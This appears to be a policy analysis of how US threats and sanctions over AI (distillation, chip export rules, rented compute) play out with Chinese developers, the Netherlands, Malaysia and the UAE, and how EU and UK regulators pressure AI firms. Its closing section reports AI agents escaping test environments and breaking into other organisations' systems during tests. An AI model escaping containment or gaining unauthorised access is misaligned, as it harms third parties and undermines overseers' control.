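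However, the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models, so it did not enforce his warning. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A developer that had heeded the warning in July would have lost access to foreign compute just like one that had ignored it. Chinese companies may conclude that complying with the next American demand won't protect them either, which raises *q*. It is also unclear whether frustration over distillation prompted the rule. Morrison Foerster places it in the context of worldwide attention to chip smuggling and the prospect of intense scrutiny by Congress.

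Moonshot reacted in the week that BIS announced the rule by abandoning a signed $150 million contract to use a cluster of B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The cluster might have opened early in 2027. Moonshot declined to comment. The rule's 90-day grace period would probably not have covered the contract, which had not yet begun.

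The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, when 15% is typical. The deposit would have been about $75 million. It is unclear how much of that money Moonshot had paid or could recover, but the terms are further evidence of how badly it wanted the chips.

Moonshot may have cancelled a day or two before the rule took effect, which would technically make the cancellation a response to an unimposed sanction. But the start date was already fixed, and the United States had offered Moonshot nothing in return for withdrawing. The company was adapting to a denial measure and faced no demand to which it could concede.

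According to The Business Times, Moonshot then stepped up its search in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers whether their processors could train its models. Large contracts in Europe would now need a US licence too.

Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, the company now expects the interval to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. This is a worst-case forecast, and BIS may still grant some licences.

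### Separating the threat, the blocking and the rule

Chinese developers were under several kinds of American pressure by late November, so delays caused by other measures could easily be mistaken for effects of the threat.

| Pressure | Start | What developers reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions and listings | July 2026, with no sign of a listing over distillation by late November | Moonshot denied the accusation, sought more Nvidia chips and released another model |
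| Blocking of distillation by Anthropic and OpenAI | Before the threat, and increasingly effective | Z.AI fell behind schedule, and Moonshot slowed down and turned to other American models |
| Export rule on rented compute | 19 November 2026 | Moonshot cancelled its Indonesian contract, and both companies faced further delays |

The schedule of the Beijing developer Z.AI helps separate the last two. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to the American companies' safeguards against distillation. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late. But the same source expected the rule to delay the release further, from the end of 2026 into 2027.

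Anthropic and OpenAI closed accounts and made their models harder to copy, which did not require convincing anyone that a sanction would follow. These measures seem to have changed the outcome more than Bessent's warning did, though they worked only where the companies controlled access. Google and Meta would have to be equally strict to stop developers from turning to their models instead.

The July statements may also have influenced suppliers. That month Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The magazine links these restrictions to export controls, not to distillation. Still, a supplier with American assets has more to fear from Washington than Moonshot does, so a threat aimed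 at a Chinese developer could mainly affect the firms that serve it.

### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

Bessent's warning left Chinese companies free to prepare for almost four months before the November rule, and the large ones had money to spend. In October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion (The Standard, *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). The companies may simply have needed the cards to serve their users, but the cards would still soften a later cut-off if Nvidia delivers them.

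A stockpile of chips protects a developer for a limited time, because rivals keep buying newer ones. Chip-making machines can keep producing for longer, as long as the owner can get spare parts and repairs. Stockpiled machines could therefore lower *s* for several years, although mostly for chipmakers and the Chinese state. Moonshot would benefit only once the machines produced chips that could train its models.

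Beijing has discouraged imports of Nvidia's advanced chips to build up a domestic industry, as Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* points out. American restrictions give developers another reason to buy Chinese chips, so the government may regard part of the damage as useful. After the November rule, 박 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper article *中기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차* that Chinese developers would concentrate on Chinese-made chips for the time being.

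The government and the developers have somewhat different interests. If Chinese chips become competitive in 2029, the state may consider a few slow years worthwhile, but a company about to sell shares can't wait that long. Moonshot preferred foreign data centres to domestic ones, and Reuters' source said China had too little capacity to replace the foreign ones.

Developers can also learn to train models with less compute. In late 2025 a Moonshot executive said that the company had trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model on the H800, an older Nvidia chip, and that American rivals had more high-end chips, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips*. Z.AI claims that GLM-5.4, released in late November 2026, matches the performance of models three or four times its size. These are the companies' own claims. Efficiency makes losing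 some chips less damaging, but rivals with more chips can adopt the same methods.

### Beijing's counter-threats

Carrying out a threat does more harm to the sender when the target can retaliate. China had shown in June 2026 that it was willing to retaliate. After the United States expanded a list of Chinese companies with alleged military links, Beijing barred its exporters from supplying ten American companies with goods with both civilian and military uses. The ten included two rare-earth producers, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

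China's greatest leverage is its dominance of the supply of rare earths, which American carmakers, chip companies and arms manufacturers need. Under the truce of late 2025, China suspended some of its export restrictions. The suspension for rare earths expires on 10 January 2027. BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies is due to return on the same day, so each government will have a measure ready if the other declines to extend its suspension.

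The unpublished listings of DeepSeek and the other companies are the best evidence that China's leverage works. Washington had approved the listings but held them back to avoid a confrontation, so China may have used an unimposed sanction more successfully than the United States did. That leverage gave only incomplete protection, however. In July Beijing promised to respond to any American action that did substantive harm, but the United States still issued its rule in November, during Trump's visit to China. China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures without specifying them.

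In October China also proposed export controls on its own AI technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including the weights and source code of some of the most advanced models. The draft could cover models as large as Kimi K3, although it exempts open-source technology. A temporary duty to register such exports took effect on 16 October and also applies to deals that place Chinese technology under foreign control.

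Beijing says that the draft controls are meant to keep AI safe and are not aimed at any country, but they could prevent a developer from settling with Washington on its own by selling itself or handing over its source code. China took a similar step in 2020, when it added algorithms to its list of controlled exports after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. The new controls would not stop Moonshot from promising to give up distillation, so they do little to explain the company's response to Bessent.

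National pride probably made open concessions harder, but the evidence is indirect. K3 had impressed Silicon Valley, and the White House responded by calling it partly stolen. If Moonshot had promised to change its methods, many people in China would have taken the promise as a confession. The commerce ministry made such a promise even more awkward by describing the dispute as one over American hegemony. A private demand from Washington would have avoided some of this awkwardness.

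### The case that leverage remains

The reports of Moonshot's resistance also show how much it depends on foreign technology. In July it paused new subscriptions so that it could serve existing subscribers. It trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Alibaba told Reuters that the claim it had supplied H200s, an advanced Nvidia chip, was "completely groundless". Other developers also depend on foreign technology. Before the rule, Tencent held contracts worth over $1.2 billion for much of a Japanese company's stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Wccftech.

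People who think that the United States still has strong leverage can argue that a high *v* works in both directions. The calculation above assumed that a developer keeps its place in the race if it refuses, even if the sender then imposes the sanction. If the sanction would cost it that place, refusing puts *v* at risk as well. Refusing then costs *p* × (*s* + *v*) on average, while complying costs *c* + *v* + *q* × *s*. The target does better to concede when

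*c* + (1 − *p*) × *v* < (*p* − *q*) × *s*

If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the target with *v* = 40, which resisted before, now concedes because the left-hand side is 20 + 16 = 36, less than the expected penalty of 50. As the sanction becomes more certain, *v* gives the target less reason to resist.

A threat to cut off a developer's access to foreign compute unless it stopped distilling might therefore have achieved more than a vague warning about the Entity List. Moonshot's expected delay of six months or more suggests the loss would be serious, though perhaps not enough to stop it from competing. The argument also depends on a high *p*, and Washington's record up to July gave Moonshot little reason to think *p* was high.

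With the November rule, the United States imposed much of that sanction without making a demand, which left it little to threaten. It could recover some leverage by offering licences to developers that met a clear condition, but BIS offers no such exchange in its summary of the rule. For this to work, developers would also have to believe that their licences would survive the next dispute between the two governments, and the licences become less valuable to them as Chinese chips improve.

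## How host states respond: chip-equipment makers and data-centre countries

Washington can also pressure Chinese developers through other countries, such as those that sell chip-making machines to China or rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Most of these countries trade heavily with the United States and some are its allies, so they should be easier to influence than Moonshot. Nonetheless, the Netherlands, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have responded to American pressure in very different ways.

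### Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China at the last minute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers then turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older but can still make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times. The Netherlands and Japan introduced licence requirements in 2023, and the Dutch ones covered ASML's more advanced DUV models.

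That October the United States went further and began restricting two less advanced models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian article based on a Reuters report. ASML struggled to get licences from two governments.

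In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might apply the foreign direct product rule to companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron if the companies kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. In September the Dutch government announced that it, rather than the United States, would license exports of ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines.

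The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she made the decision "for our security", since the chips could have military uses. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* points out that the new prime minister, Dick Schoof, had run the Dutch intelligence service and was highly sceptical of China's intentions. His predecessor, Mark Rutte, had mainly tried to protect trade. Schoof's government might therefore have tightened the controls for security reasons even without any threat.

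The details also suggest American influence. The US Commerce Department had updated its own rules a day earlier, and the Dutch text used the American wording on lithography. But the Netherlands lost almost nothing by the decision, because Washington was already blocking these sales, and ASML said that little would change. The Dutch government also regained control over its own exports. Its decision therefore looks more like a response to the restriction the United States imposed in 2023 than to the threat of July 2024.

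Maintenance is a better test of the threat, because restricting it would have been expensive. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced chip factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found that ASML and Tokyo Electron still could in 2026, so neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had matched the American ban.

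The United States did not punish the Netherlands and Japan for resisting its demands on maintenance. Its December 2024 rule, which widened American control over foreign-made equipment, exempted countries with equivalent controls, including both of them. The exemption rewarded the two governments for controls they had already adopted, but left them little reason to accept the maintenance demands.

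In April 2025 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for some additional measuring and inspection equipment, again citing security. It may also have wanted to protect its exemption.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making equipment and its maintenance. The Senate version, described in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), allows a conditional extension of up to 90 days. After the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine national security. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the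 end of May 2027, or the end of August with the full extension.

The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

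The Dutch government openly opposes the US MATCH Act. It has called the act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and says export controls are a national decision, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, and his trade minister raised the matter in Washington. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was focusing on preventing the act from passing. If it passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it.

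This plan makes sense only if the Dutch government thinks American officials would still have a choice. Under the act, they can extend the deadline, decide that diplomacy has not yet failed, or permit maintenance. Officials could similarly avoid a sanction under the Pelly Amendment by declining to certify a country. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only the bare minimum, at least on spare parts from other suppliers. The deadline would still make the threat more believable, because officials who did nothing would have to explain themselves to a Congress that had voted for action.

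### Why a believable deadline may still fail

The Netherlands would gain little by giving in, because ASML would lose much the same Chinese business whether the Dutch matched the American controls or refused and Washington applied its own rule. In the earlier calculation, this makes the cost of complying (*c*) about as large as the cost of the sanction (*s*), so the threat can fail even if the target is nearly certain that the sanction will follow.

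Suppose the Chinese business at stake is worth 100, and Chinese retaliation against a Dutch ban would cost another 10. Complying then costs 110. If there is a 90% chance that Washington will act, refusing costs 90 on average, so the Dutch government is better off refusing. It has a reason to comply only if it gains something else, such as the right to decide on licences itself. If that right is worth 25, complying costs 85 and becomes the better choice.

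This may explain why the Dutch government did not take over the restrictions on the 1970i and 1980i until 11 months after Washington imposed them. By then ASML had already lost the sales, but the government could still regain control of the licences. If the government did the same under the MATCH Act, the threat would have failed, but the sanction would eventually have led to a matching Dutch rule.

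ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29% (Zhang) or 33% (IO+) in 2025. Its chief financial officer warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. The December version of the act would do less damage if the Commerce Department granted permission readily.

Japan may have more to lose in the long run. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies are already at or near the frontier in etching and deposition tools, which Tokyo Electron sells, but still lag in lithography. A Chinese factory that replaced its Japanese tools might never buy from Japan again.

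Chinese chipmakers have also had time to prepare, and bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little immediate effect on them. Maintenance still gives Washington some leverage. IO+ reports that without ASML's help, the machines would produce fewer usable chips after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk is less certain, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers for this work, who could stay behind and work for the factories.

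China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, according to IO+. ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by following American ones, much as Chinese airlines in 2012 could not comply with both the EU and China.

Dutch resistance predates the deadline, since Rutte's government had already differed from Washington over maintenance. But the deadline gave the government an American bill to campaign against, and the campaign will make a later concession more embarrassing. Dutch officials also complain of a double standard, because American companies such as Nvidia can still sell some advanced chips to China. Until the act passes, lobbying costs the Netherlands much less than complying would, and the softer rule on maintenance suggests that pressure on Congress can work. The Senate version also emphasises "positive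 incentives" for allies more strongly, and these, if valuable enough, could persuade the Dutch government more easily than a firmer deadline.

### Malaysia's export permit

Malaysia's data centres house many American chips, though the country makes no lithography machines. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips partly because of Chinese demand for rented computing power.

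The United States first pressed Malaysia informally. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked him to monitor every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips. He set up a task force with the digital minister, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that a draft American rule would restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. The report, which the Bangkok Post ran as *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, relied on unnamed sources and said the rule might change. The same month, Malaysia began to require a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) described this requirement on 14 July, although some later accounts date it to 2026.

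Judging by the timing, American pressure probably prompted the permit requirement, but the draft rule was only part of that pressure. A week before Evertiq's report, Trump had announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, and Malaysia may have wanted to protect its trade with the United States as much as its chip supply. Malaysian officials had also been working on closer monitoring since March.

The draft rule of 2025 did not take effect, and no licence requirement for Malaysia followed for another 16 months. The permits may have caused part of this delay, but the Trump administration was generally reluctant to update chip controls in this period and might have waited anyway.

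### What Malaysian officials could see

The permit requirement had gaps. Companies had to give 30 days' notice before sending the chips abroad but needed no licence to import them. Data centres did not have to say who used their chips, although people in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business and asked them for some information about their customers. Nvidia's contract terms were therefore stricter, on paper, than Malaysian law.

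The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a server rack found in Shanghai held 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack in late 2025, several months after Malaysia's permit requirement began. Gigabyte says that it had all the necessary export permits and a signed promise that the buyer would not resell the rack to restricted destinations. One rack cannot show how many chips left Malaysia, but this one was traced through Gigabyte and people who had seen a Chinese company's financing documents, apparently not through Malaysia's permit system.

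Malaysian officials were slow to investigate Speedmatrix, the local arm of Megaspeed. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating the company because it had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Three days later, after the scandal around Megaspeed had spread, his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips.

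On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of the buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. By then the permit requirement had been in force for more than 16 months. An official who doesn't know which companies hold the chips can hardly tell when one of them fails to apply for a permit.

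This is strong evidence that Malaysia had complied on paper up to that point. It had made promises and adopted a rule, the first two of the four levels of response, but there is little sign that it had changed what companies did with their chips.

Malaysia may have been unable or unwilling to enforce the rule, or both. Nvidia and its manufacturing partners know far more about where the chips go than Malaysian customs officers do, so the request for a list was reasonable. But the government could have required importers to register when it introduced the permits. Johari had said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports, which would give the government much of the information it lacks if he carries it out.

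### The licence requirement of November 2026

On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule restricted Chinese developers' access to rented compute. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS will decide on licences case by case, considering, among other things, how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This gives governments some reason to improve on both, but doing so only makes each licence more likely to be granted.

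Malaysia responded quickly. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies Washington had blacklisted, and by the end of the month it had directed operators using the most advanced chips to follow the American rule.

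These promises came too late to be a response to the threatened licence requirement. They may have been a response to the rule's further threats, which had not been carried out, including import restrictions on countries that "tolerate evasion". Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also set a limit, telling parliament on 1 December that he would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*).

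Banks had reacted before the rule appeared. Executives told The Straits Times in mid-November that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One said no lender would finance a company once the United States began to investigate it. The threat could therefore affect data centres through their lenders while the government was still deciding what to do.

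The damage to the whole economy looks smaller. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. But in the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and a quarter of current construction postponed, the restrictions would lower economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points. The government has to weigh that loss against what it would lose by turning away Chinese customers, who may account for half of the business.

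Data centres have another reason to be careful about cooperating. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that a 2023 control already covered chips abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. A data centre that opens its records might therefore reveal an old violation it had not known about. That risk would make it harder for its government to collect the information Washington wants.

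### Singapore and Thailand

Singapore enforced its own laws sooner. By July 2025 its prosecutors had charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled suppliers about where AI servers would end up, in a case that also involved shipments to Malaysia. Singapore also investigated Megaspeed that year, but said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American authorities.

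Thailand did much less in public. When reporters asked about possible American restrictions in 2025, the government said it was awaiting details.

Despite these differences, all three countries received the same licence requirement in November 2026, although Singapore had not been in the 2025 draft rule. BIS may have judged the countries by smuggling risk rather than by their efforts to prevent it. That would be a sensible way to protect the chips, but it is a poor way to encourage cooperation, because a government that prosecutes smugglers can expect the same restriction as one that has yet to act. BIS could still reward Singapore by approving its licences more readily.

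Washington could also make enforcement easier for all three. Exporters' monthly reports will list the recipients of exempt shipments, and licence applications should identify most other recipients. If BIS shared this information, Malaysia would have most of the list that Johari asked for, and it would be easier to tell whether his government was unable or unwilling to act.

### The United Arab Emirates

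The UAE gave up more and got more in return. Its leading AI company, G42, had used equipment from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but in late 2023, under American pressure, it said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

G42 needed American approval to buy advanced chips, so a single decision by Washington could either deny it its best source of computing power or give it a large advantage over its rivals. Because the threat and the reward came together, the result can't show how well a threat would have worked without the offer.

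The rewards grew further in July 2026, when BIS gave the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American technology companies access to advanced chips in the country without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) attributes this partly to the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. But it also cites the country's military cooperation and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, so better controls alone might not have been enough.

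G42 and Core42 have this access only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. The deadline favours Washington because the access ends if BIS does nothing. In most of the older cases, American officials had to act to impose a sanction, and the target could hope they would lose interest.

The November rule left these privileges in place. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it also gave the UAE a presumption of approval for the licences it still needs, while the five other countries face case-by-case decisions.

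### Why the responses differed

| | Netherlands | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | ASML needs American parts, but American chipmakers need ASML | Data centres need American chips | G42 needs American chips |
| Cost of complying | Much of ASML's Chinese business | Up to half of data-centre business, and costly inspections | Chinese suppliers, and perhaps G42's Emirati ownership |
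| Assurance | Exemption in 2024, followed by a new demand from Congress | Better chance of a licence | Licence-free chips for named companies, with an end date for G42 |
| Response | Accepted controls that cost little, but not limits on maintenance | Promises and a permit requirement, with little enforcement | Broke with Chinese suppliers |

Some of these differences reflect how much the United States depends on each country. The Netherlands can resist more openly because ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Cutting ASML off from American technology would also endanger American chipmakers, and the Dutch government knows this. Malaysia has no such leverage, which may be why its ministers promised to comply instead of rejecting the rule.

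But Malaysia depends on American chips about as much as the UAE does, and its conduct changed less. One likely reason is that the demand on the UAE was much easier to meet. A single company with close ties to the government could replace its Chinese equipment, and American officials could check that it had. Malaysia had to track thousands of chips through private companies, many of which earned money from the customers Washington wanted them to refuse.

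The targets also differed in how sure they could be that complying would help them. G42 could see which chips it would get, while a Malaysian data centre that turned away its Chinese customers would still have to apply for a licence. The Malaysian government could not count on better treatment on other issues either, since the United States proposed new tariffs on Malaysia in the same month as the licence requirement. The Dutch government received its exemption in 2024, but members of Congress demanded more two years later.

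In both the UAE and Southeast Asia, American ownership is the surest way to get relief. G42 can keep its access by becoming an American company, and American companies in Malaysia need no licence if their suppliers report the shipments. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres and cloud services. Favouring American companies may make diversion easier to prevent, but it gives Malaysia little reason to strengthen its own inspectorate, because local operators would still need licences even if the inspectors did their job well.

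## Threats by governments and regulators against AI companies in their own markets

A government that wants to change how an AI company behaves in the country's market can threaten a new law, a fine, the loss of a public contract or a ban on the product. A company facing a fine has to make much the same calculation as a state facing a trade restriction.

### How a threatened law can produce voluntary change

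Legislators sometimes threaten to regulate an industry unless it changes its conduct, which implies a promise not to regulate if it does. Companies therefore have to judge whether the legislators have the votes to pass a bill and whether they would drop the bill if the industry changed voluntarily.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) modelled bargaining between a regulator and a polluter. A later version, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), concluded that voluntary agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending on the strength of the threat and which side has more bargaining power.

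Suppose a law would make a factory cut its pollution by 10 tonnes, at a cost of 10 per tonne, and has a 50% chance of passing. Without an agreement, the factory expects to lose 50. If an agreement lets it choose its own methods, each tonne costs only 8, so it would rather agree to cut 6 tonnes, for 48, than wait for the law. If the regulator values each tonne at 20, and passing and enforcing the law would cost it 40, the law is worth 160 to the regulator, or 80 after allowing for the 50% chance. The regulator should therefore accept any agreement to cut at least 4 tonnes.

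The two sides could therefore settle on 4 to 6 tonnes, well short of the 10 the law would require. If the law were certain to pass, the range would rise to between 8 and 12 tonnes, and a regulator that bargained well could get more than the law required. A voluntary change is likely to be weaker than the law when companies doubt the law will pass, or when the regulator is eager to avoid the trouble of passing it.

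A threat against a whole industry also gives each company an incentive to leave compliance to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a common target. In the model, some companies still have a reason to join a voluntary agreement, even though others benefit without taking part.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme offers some evidence. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies faced no fines for missing these targets, but Congress had just told the agency to write strict limits for many of the same substances. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, estimated that taking part reduced chemical companies' releases by about 28% in 1991–93. They also found that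 the prospect of avoiding liability and expensive future rules encouraged companies to join.

Gamper-Rabindran (2006) questioned the size of this effect. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and American law was already phasing them out. When she excluded them, she no longer found that the programme had reduced the chemical industry's emissions. Part of the 28% reduction may therefore be due to a law Congress had already passed rather than to companies' fear of a new one.

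Lawyers also disagree about whether regulators should rely on threats. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends threats in industries that are changing quickly, where a regulator knows too little to write a good rule, but thinks they are much harder to justify in settled ones. Brito (2014) worries about agencies that make policy through threats they have no power to enforce. AI fits Wu's description of a changing industry. Brito's concern applies less to the European Union, which passed a law before threatening AI developers with fines.

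### What developers did before the EU could fine them

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers therefore had a year in which they knew the rules and when penalties would begin.

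Many AI developers signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with their obligations under the EU AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X, the social media company linked to the developer xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have also been applying the code's safety measures. Its AI Office, which enforces these obligations, held technical talks with them and regards such talks as its "first tool of choice".

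Signing the code is weak evidence that a company changed its conduct, especially since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety policies before the code existed. A company that stays outside the code gains less than a free-rider in Dawson and Segerson's model, because it still has to obey the law. Providers may have responded to the threat of a fine by documenting what they were already doing, without doing much more.

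The training data rules give a clearer result, since outsiders can see whether a company has published a summary. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had provided little or no information. After the Commission gained its powers, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A year's notice of possible fines had not been enough to make these companies do so. Some may have been unsure whether the rules covered them. Others may have feared that a full summary would help copyright holders sue them, and so cost them more than the expected fine.

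In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, also used persuasion, with similar results. It spent two years examining how developers use personal data to train their models. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* lists the ten that made or promised changes, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* describes the changes as clearer information for the public, better assessments of the effects on individuals, and easier ways to request access or deletion. But the ICO also found that many developers still did not know well enough whether their training data contained personal information, which may make some of the promises hard to keep.

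### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The Commission asked about copyright, and it also asked some developers of advanced models how they protected those models from theft, what access they gave outside testers and how they monitored models after release.

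A request for information is several steps away from a penalty. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second demand and then impose a fine. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can test the model itself or order the company to make changes. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

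A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of at most €600 million. If it saw a one-in-five chance of the full fine, its expected loss would be €120 million. It would accept that risk rather than adopt a safety measure that delayed a new model and cost it €200 million in sales. The threat of losing the European market would be much greater, provided the developer believed it.

On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to questions about a series of accidents during tests. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had then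 found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Regnier named no model and set no deadline.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the accidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law required, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still did not know how many there had been. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents had done. If so, a heavier fine would not help them report those accidents.

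In its November questions, the Commission also asked the two companies how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, 2026), but the Commission has not published them. Even if the replies describe real improvements, fear of a fine may not have caused those improvements, because both companies already had strong reasons to tighten their tests after breaking into other people's systems.

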